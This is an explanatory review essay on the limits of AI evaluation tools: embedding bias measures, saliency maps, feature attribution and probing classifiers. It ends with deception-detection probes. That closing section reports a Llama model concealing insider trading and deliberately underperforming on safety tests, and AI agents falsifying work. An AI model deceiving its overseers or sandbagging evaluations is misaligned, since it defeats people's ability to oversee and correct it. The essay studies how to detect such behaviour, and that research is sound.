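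Gonen and Goldberg measured how much of this bias was left. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words from the original embedding and had software sort their treated versions into two clusters. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before treatment. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy. Another team's method, which trained an embedding to be neutral from the start, left similar traces.

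These results refute the claim that the treatment removes gender bias. They don't show how much harm remains, because Gonen and Goldberg didn't test an application either. A program that sorts CVs could use the remaining pattern, depending on how people train and use the program. By December 2018, one of the original builders, Adam Kalai, had co-written *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, which calls the 2016 embedding "supposedly debiased".

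### From embeddings to applications

Developers had been using WEAT to judge whether they were making software fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether lower WEAT bias scores meant fairer software, using hundreds of trained models. They made embeddings more or less biased, measured each with WEAT, built it into an application and measured the bias there. One application worked out whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence about a nurse treating a farmer "because she was screaming", a biased system may fail to link "she" to the farmer. The other application detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

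No correlation held across all the experiments. For pronouns, the team found a moderate positive correlation with word2vec embeddings but none with embeddings from fastText, another common program. They found no overall relationship for English hate speech and no overall positive correlation in Spanish. They conclude that developers should test applications directly, but still recommend WEAT for describing human texts.

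Part of the mismatch came from the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the application tests themselves. The correlations for pronouns became moderate to high, while those for hate speech stayed near zero. Even where the two are correlated, a good WEAT score does not guarantee an unbiased application. With a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun system's accuracy was still about 0.1 lower on one group of sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

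The main cautions came from different people at different times:

| Caution | From the builders | From critics |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy software excludes the query words | Mikolov and colleagues, 2013; Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016, in an appendix | Nissim and colleagues, 2019, as their main argument |
| Debiasing may leave indirect bias | Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016, in the body of the paper | Gonen and Goldberg, 2019, with measurements |
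| Small collections give unstable distances | – | Antoniak and Mimno, 2018 |
| WEAT doesn't reliably predict bias in applications | – | Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, 2020 |

Despite these problems, embeddings trained on large bodies of ordinary text do contain gender and other social stereotypes. Several measures show this, and some match outside evidence such as employment figures. The homemaker analogy adds almost no further evidence.

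### Do bias scores predict what current models do?

Modern language models don't give each word one fixed list of numbers, so developers mostly test them with questions. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared artificial tests of gender bias with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on every artificial test. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected from choosing a size at random. The study covered only seven models, all now old.

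*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reached the opposite conclusion. It measured how much more often a model chose each of 40 occupations when a sentence contained "he" rather than "she", first from the model's word probabilities and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The correlation between the two was at least 0.94 in every model. But both measurements used the same sentences, so the result is better evidence that stereotypes persist across formats than that a test predicts behaviour in a different task. The amount of bias can also change while the correlation stays high. In the largest Llama 3 model, average bias fell from 22 to 10 per cent while the pattern across occupations stayed much the same.

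Tests that resemble the eventual decision seem to predict it better. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned the association test into a prompt that asks a model to match words with groups. GPT-4 did well on standard bias benchmarks, yet in one run it paired all eight negative words with "black" and all eight positive ones with "white". It was also more likely to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white candidates for executive ones. Across eight models, the new test predicted such decisions better than a measure based on embeddings did. Bai and colleagues designed the decisions to match the stereotypes, and made the model choose between two people.

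A model's association between names and status can have little effect on its decisions when it has real evidence to go on. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite. When asked to guess status, Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. When it scored otherwise identical applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, the average difference was a hundredth of a point. Across the models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with only eight models. The applications were synthetic and set out the relevant evidence clearly, so the result may not hold for decisions where the evidence is less clear.

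Changing a model's associations can still affect its decisions. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three models to give "women" and "men" more equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In most settings, classifiers built on these models then made fairer predictions about credit, employment and income. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, though the training may have changed other things too. The result also doesn't mean that a model's bias score predicts how fair a classifier built on it will be.

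Even a score taken from the decision itself can mislead if it averages probabilities and the application acts only on the most probable answer. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six models that companies offer for automated decisions. Five gave women more favourable answers than men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. One of them, clef-flash, was also asked to guess who wrote children's phrases that contained no clue to gender. Between "girl" and "boy", it gave "girl" an average probability of only 59 per cent, but when its top answer was one of the two, that answer was "girl" 89 per cent of the time.

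## Does a saliency map explain a model's decision?

"Importance" in a saliency map can mean that a small change to a pixel would change the model's output, or that the output would have been different if the pixel had been black. A pixel can be important in one sense and not the other, but the map doesn't show which sense its makers meant.

### Three ways to make a map

The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" by 0.03, the gradient for that pixel is 3. Software calculates the gradient for every pixel and colours the pixels with the largest values.

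A gradient describes only what happens very close to the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output equals x when x is between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 when x is larger. If x is 2, a small change in x leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is 0 and a gradient map would leave x blank. Yet raising x from 0 to 2 is all that changed the output from 0 to 1.

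Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline that stands for "no input", usually a black image, and moves to the real input in small steps. The software averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in the input:

score of input i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient for i along the path.

Four steps are enough for the tiny network:

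| Value of x on the path | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.75 | 1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5 and x changed by 2, so x scores 1, which is the whole change in the output. With many inputs, the scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

The gradient of 0 still correctly measures how a small change to x from its current value would affect the output. Integrated gradients instead divides the total change in output between the baseline and the current input among the input features.

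Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which works on a late layer of an image classifier. The layer contains many coarse grids, often 14 by 14 squares, that each record where some pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient for the chosen class, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero. If two grids have weights of 2 and −1 for "dog", a square with activations of 3 and 1 scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A square with activations of 0 and 4 totals −4, which becomes 0.

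The grid becomes a smooth, blurry patch when it is enlarged to fit the photo. To sharpen it, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it by the output of guided backpropagation, an older variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

### What the builders offered

Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses. Earlier in the paper, though, they applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and suggested that retina specialists might use the maps to build trust in its predictions and to decide borderline cases. They supported this with a single retinal image, in which the high scores fell on visible lesions.

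Sundararajan and colleagues also pointed out, in a numbered remark in the middle of the paper, that another respectable method can give a different answer. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley method, which comes from economics, gives half to each. They called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result, but a doctor who sees only one map cannot tell that there was a choice of method.

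The main text of the Grad-CAM paper has no section on limitations. It describes the map as showing "where the model has to look to make the particular decision". To check this, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of an image one at a time and measured how much the model's score fell. The rank correlation between these drops and the values in Grad-CAM's map was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did better than the alternatives they tried, but its correlation was far below 1, which would mean perfect agreement.

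In another experiment, 54 crowdworkers compared maps from two networks that had given the same correct answer. On average, they rated the network that was more accurate overall as more reliable. Because both networks were right about every image, the experiment could not show whether a map helps people notice a wrong answer.

One of the Grad-CAM paper's own examples suggests that a saliency map might not explain a model's decision. Selvaraju and colleagues subtly altered a photo of a cat and a dog until the network was more than 99.99 per cent sure that it showed an airliner. Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still marked the animals, and the researchers presented this as evidence that the method is robust. For users, it also shows that a map can mark a cat accurately even when the model has ruled out "cat" as its answer.

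### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two control comparisons. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and redrew the map at each stage. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

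| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Failed |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed |

With guided backpropagation, the map of a bird hardly changed even after every weight had been randomized. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores was soon unrelated to the original, but the outline of the bird remained visible. When the baseline is black, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness, so the picture still shows through even if the gradients are noise.

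Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the model, and its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. People expect a good explanation of the answer "bird" to look like a bird, so an outline of one can easily convince them.

The results also cast doubt on the crowdworker experiment, which used guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues note that a map can depend on a network's architecture, the way its layers are arranged, even if it does not reflect what the network has learned. The crowdworkers compared two networks with different architectures, so they may have been responding to that difference.

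Adebayo and colleagues end their paper by describing their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Their abstract reads much more like a verdict, since in it they call methods that fail the tests inadequate for debugging a model or explaining what it learned. Others also took the work as a verdict. For example, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review, describes guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as independent of a model's parameters and training data.

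### Was the test fair?

By then, Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, had shown that this claim was too strong. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in each picture, so a trained network should respond to it and a random network may well do so too. Similar maps from the two networks could then both be correct.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they put two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each marked both photos when the network was random and only the espresso when it was trained. Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods, on tasks built for the purpose, but the result is enough to refute the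 claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They still agree with the principle behind the test, that nobody should explain a model with a method that ignores it.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that conclusions about saliency maps for images did not carry over directly to text.

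Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) bring together several faults in the weight test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Randomising from the output backwards leaves the early layers intact, so much of the original information still flows through the network. Noise also scores well on the test, because a method that produced only random speckle would give a completely different map each time and appear extremely sensitive to the model.

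They proposed two revisions. One averages the maps from 50 slightly altered copies of each image to remove noise before comparison. Noise hurt gradient methods most, but removing it shrank the largest gap between methods only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise seems to account for a small part of the gap. The other revision measures how much more disordered a map becomes once all the weights are random. It ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 order.

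All the methods produced at least slightly different maps when the model's weights changed, so they all pass if the only question is whether they respond to the model. But they also scored poorly in absolute terms, and in some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a map of random numbers. The revised tests are not fully reliable either. Hedström and colleagues scored the tests' reliability from 0 to 1, and the new versions usually beat the original, but none scored above 0.74.

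Developers can also design a method to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified existing methods by making the possible labels compete for each pixel. The paper claims only that this "possibly" improves the maps, which is appropriate, since passing shows only that a map responds to the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) claims more after applying the 2018 test to a new image classifier and finding that the maps change when the weights are random. It takes this to suggest that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees", although random speckle would also pass the test.

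### The same score, opposite answers

Methods that give each input a score are called feature attribution methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some of the most popular ones can't reliably answer the questions people use them to answer. The result covers methods that are both complete, like integrated gradients, and linear, which means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own. This includes SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley approach.

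Suppose two models score loan applications using a single number, x. Model A's score is x/4. Model B's score rises to 1 at x = 1, then falls by 0.5 for each further unit. Both models give 0.5 to an applicant with x = 2, and both give 0 at the baseline of x = 0. By completeness, x gets an attribution of 0.5 in both. Raising x to 2.2 would increase the applicant's score to 0.55 under model A but lower it to 0.4 under model B, so the attribution can't tell the applicant whether raising x would help.

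Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two kinds of behaviour near an input, there are two models that behave in those ways but receive the same attribution, provided the models are about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. Someone who has only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than a guess about which behaviour the model has. A positive score for a feature doesn't imply that increasing it will increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores it.

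The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well the methods could be used to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, such as credit applications, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests scored single pixels, so they are weaker evidence on whether a map can pick out a whole region.

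Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in *Nature* that used Shapley values to study who should be eligible for cancer trials. The paper concluded that criteria with values near zero had no effect on the trial's estimate of survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the values, though it may still be correct.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, which can be slow. In their example, a test of whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten pixels needs about 20,000 runs to catch over 90 per cent of cases where it does, even if the output can't change too abruptly.

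The 2017 paper argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable rules, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied new sets of rules that do single it out. Those rules determine how to divide the credit, but the loan applicant still doesn't know whether to raise x. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs separately can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs together.

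### Attention weights

Many language models calculate attention weights, which set how much information each word contributes when the model processes another. Because the model uses these weights, researchers often displayed them as an explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned in the related-work section of a 2017 paper that attention is only one route by which a word can influence the output.

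In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights in text classifiers often agreed poorly with gradient scores, and that very different weights often gave nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time while leaving the rest of the model alone, which doesn't show that a model could have learned those weights. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. But on some of the datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter's own models did about as well with equal weights for every word, so the attention weights there could hardly explain much. Attention remains a possible clue to a model's decision, but it needs to be tested for each model and task.

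### Heat maps on chest X-rays

Medical researchers adopted saliency maps quickly, partly because having radiologists outline disease by hand is expensive. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Two radiologists outlined the correct areas, and three others did so independently to provide a human benchmark.

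The team scored the maps in two ways. The first divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover. The second counts a hit if the brightest point of the map is anywhere inside the correct area. The two scores can differ greatly. On one X-ray showing fluid around a lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest point was a hit.

Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods were significantly worse than the radiologists at locating disease. The gap was widest for small areas, complicated shapes and conditions that appeared in several places. In the July 2022 version of the paper, the model had about a 97 per cent chance of ranking an X-ray with a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, above one without. But the brightest point on the map fell on the device in only 36 per cent of cases.

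Saporta and colleagues cautioned in the abstract of that preprint that this doesn't reveal whether the maps were bad or the model was relying on something else. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in October 2022, the caveat was in the introduction but no longer in the abstract. The publicity still included the main caution. Harvard Medical School's headline was *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, and Ridley's trade-press report, *Solving the 'black box'*, quoted the team as saying that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

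The missing caveat matters because a map can highlight something irrelevant to the task and still correctly show what the model relies on. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, investigated the kind of model that dozens of studies had proposed for diagnosing COVID-19. If the X-rays of infected patients come from one collection and those of healthy people from another, a model can score well by recognising the collection. The Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, describes this as an extreme form of confounding, made more likely by the scarcity of data on a new disease.

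Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team built and audited hundreds of models, and that their performance dropped on X-rays from new sources. Saliency maps then helped find the shortcuts, including text markers outside the lungs. A map that marks a letter in the corner of an X-ray would score very badly in a comparison with radiologists, but it could be the most useful map in the study. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* reports that DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals had used these models, mainly because doctors were diagnosing COVID-19 with laboratory tests.

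A saliency map that highlights the right part of an image is still weak evidence of how the model reached its decision. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that such a map shows where in the image a model responded, but not which feature it responded to. If the map marks part of a lung, the doctor may assume that the model detected pneumonia there, when it may have responded to the edge of the heart or the texture of the image. They want developers to earn trust by testing systems thoroughly on varied groups of patients, and think explanations are more useful for auditing a system than for justifying its decision about one patient.

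The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, which John Mongan and colleagues published in 2020, lists saliency maps as an example of an explanation method. Under the checklist, researchers who use such a method should describe it and report how they validated it. A paper that prints a few convincing heat maps without any validation therefore doesn't meet the checklist.

### Using a map to find faults

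Saliency maps have been most useful when people treated them as a reason to investigate. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM maps suggested that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The researchers checked the training photos and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total number of photos the same, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

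Sundararajan and colleagues found a design fault in a chemistry network in a similar way. Integrated gradients gave identical scores to atoms bonded to different neighbours. This seemed odd, so they examined the network's design and saw that it wasn't properly combining information about atoms and their bonds.

In both cases, evidence from outside the map settled the matter, and it would have exposed a false alarm just as well. A map that shows nothing suspicious is less reassuring. Maps of a few X-rays may miss a shortcut that the model uses on others, and even on those few, a score near zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the marker in the corner. An auditor who suspects the marker can cover it and run the model again.

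## Does a successful probe show that a model uses the information?

A probe can predict a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. Researchers demonstrated this around 2020 in experiments on grammar. This limitation matters more now that people use similar probes as lie detectors.

### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell verbs from other words, using a language model's activations for each word. The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

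p(verb) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels that people have given the words. Some researchers use a small neural network as the probe instead, because it can pick up patterns that a weighted sum would miss.

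A probe is trained separately from the model, which stays unchanged, so the probe's accuracy can't establish whether the model uses the same information. Early work largely assumed that it did. Belinkov (2021), who had used the method for years, calls this disconnect a main limitation in the survey *Probing Classifiers*. Belinkov also asks whether a score such as 87.8 per cent is high or low. It would be unimpressive if 90 per cent of the words had the same label, or if a probe did as well on a copy of the model with random weights.

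### Giving words random labels

A probe can also score well by memorising. If it can recognise the word "walk" from the activations, it can learn to answer "verb" every time, even if the model has worked out nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control comparison for this. They gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tag 12 and "ran" always tag 3. A probe can get these tags right only by learning them word by word. They then defined

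selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95 per cent on real labels and 60 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. Another that scores 96 and 91 per cent has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorisation may account for much of its accuracy on the real labels.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. On the model's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on the second layer but more selective, at 31.4 points, so which layer looked better depended on the measure used.

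The control task has faults of its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task is unlike language because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that appeared to be the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. Belinkov adds that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences.

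*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, one of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control.

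*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. Even if they do, the model may not use that information.

### Tense in a task that doesn't need it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to read two sentences and decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this version, so information about it could not help a network do the task.

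A probe could still read tense from one of these networks with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 82.9 per cent on the same kind of network trained on an equally large set of sentences in mixed tenses. Probing for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to about 63 per cent in both versions, still above chance. They also built an artificial task in which only the first letter of each string mattered, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, though less easily in smaller networks.

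These networks were much simpler than current language models, and the experiments don't show how often models store information without using it. But they show that a probe can be highly accurate even when the information is useless for the task. Ravichander and colleagues therefore advise against using probes to identify what a model relies on, though they think probes can help people tell whether a network's activations contain information that another program could use.

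### Removing the information

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, erased the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe could do little better than always choosing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

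Before anything was removed, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent because it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
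| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT clearly hurt its performance. A probe could also find the start of a phrase with 85.1 per cent accuracy, but removing that information did no harm. They found no correlation between the probe's accuracy on a property and how much removing that property hurt performance, though six properties are too few to rule one out. They also conclude that BERT depends on grammatical relations, but their evidence for this is weaker, because erasing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage.

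Elazar and colleagues urge caution about drawing causal conclusions from their own method. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also remove other information correlated with the property. BERT may also have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing the boundary information lowered its accuracy by about one point.

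Some probes do find information that a model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Mario Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. They had to change the activations to learn that the model used the information the probe had found.

### The BERT pipeline

Older natural language processing (NLP) software often worked in stages. It identified parts of speech, then sentence structure, then names, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported the same sequence inside BERT.

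For each task, they trained a series of probes. The first could read only the word embeddings that enter BERT, known as layer 0. The next could also read layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. They recorded Δ, the number of points that each new layer ℓ added to the score, and calculated an average:

expected layer = Σ ℓΔ / Σ Δ.

If three layers add 10, 4 and 2 points, the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 16 = 1.5. Basic grammar tasks had lower expected layers than tasks that depend on meaning. A second measure, based on how much weight the probes gave to each layer, showed the same general trend.

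Both measures describe where a probe can find the labels. The average also leaves out whatever a probe can decode from layer 0. In a smaller version of BERT, a probe already got 89 per cent of part-of-speech labels right at that layer. Information about meaning was spread across most of the network, so it had no clear place in a sequence.

Tenney and colleagues gave the main caveat in the second section of their paper, under the heading "Limitations". They called the work exploratory and wrote that observing a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". But their abstract refers to "the regions responsible for each step", which sounds like a claim about what BERT does. In a version of the abstract on Google Research's website, parts of speech are "processed earliest". The conference poster describes the tasks as appearing in an order "reflecting the traditional NLP pipeline!" Anyone who later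 repeated the stronger claim could have taken it from the researchers' own abstract or poster.

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT processes each property where Tenney and colleagues' pipeline places it, by removing the properties one layer at a time. Their results for names agreed with the pipeline, with late layers mattering most. The pipeline places parts of speech early, but removing them did the most damage in layer 11 of 12, where it lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points. When the target word was hidden, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12. Elazar and colleagues used the smaller BERT, but Tenney and colleagues had reported the same general order in both sizes.

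In their 2022 paper *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the evidence and found no conclusive support for a pipeline-like separation between layers. They still thought BERT's structure reflected linguistic categories, but in a more complicated way than layers alone could explain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) lists both papers one after the other in its references, so some later readers will have come across both.

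A related finding was useful even though it didn't settle how BERT works. Belinkov reports that results from probes and other methods suggested that lower layers handle local patterns and higher layers handle longer-range ones. This led Qingqing Cao and colleagues in 2020 to redesign a question-answering system so that its lower layers processed the question and the passage separately. They could test the idea by checking whether the system still answered correctly.

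### From truth to lies

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* ("LLM" means large language model). They trained a classifier on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones, including statements that the model only read. By the usual definition, lying means asserting something you believe to be false, so a model isn't lying when it only reads a false statement.

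Even a probe for true statements may be detecting something simpler. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on versions containing "not". It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on ordinary statements. On negated ones, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, which means they ranked the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. They may have detected that "Paris" and "France" belong together, and so ranked "Paris is not in France" as true. Probes from the middle layers handled negation much better.

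Studies seem to conflict on whether truth probes work on new kinds of material. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations and short questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes generally failed on new tasks. According to the limitations section of *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, its probes probably detect a mixture of fact and widely held belief, and the study did not examine whether the models use this information.

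*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests how both could be right. Its probes scored above 0.95 on the type of material they were trained on, and a probe trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four. A probe trained on an unusual type of lying scored only about 0.28 on those five, but one trained on all the types together did well on all of them. A model may therefore have a general direction for truth even if a probe trained on one type of example misses it.

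### What the builders of a deception probe claimed

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) went beyond true and false statements in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on simple examples, such as responses to instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes on a Llama model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. They warn in the abstract that current performance is "insufficient as a robust defence against deception", and say in the introduction that they had tested the idea only in simpler settings than those that worry them most.

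Apollo Research's announcement (2025) opened with the question of whether you can tell from the activations when a language model is lying. In a comment on the announcement on the forum LessWrong, a reader described the result as an accuracy of "basically 96-99%". The reader kept the main caveat, that more sophisticated deception would be harder to detect, but mistook the figure for accuracy when it was an AUROC. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, not how many lies it catches once someone has decided how high a score should trigger an alarm.

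In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of cases with the threshold set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent with it set to 1 per cent. The agents were Gemini models, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of what they did. The probe could therefore help an auditor find falsified work, but it could not measure Gemini's internal states.

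FAR.AI, a research institute, makes the stronger claim in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that tools for reading a model's internals "can access hidden knowledge". In the case of lying, a test can support this claim only if the lies contradict what the model believes.

### Testing the probes on new lies

In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to provide such lies. They first reran the 2025 probe and found an error in the released code for setting its threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive responses at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, down from at least 96 per cent.

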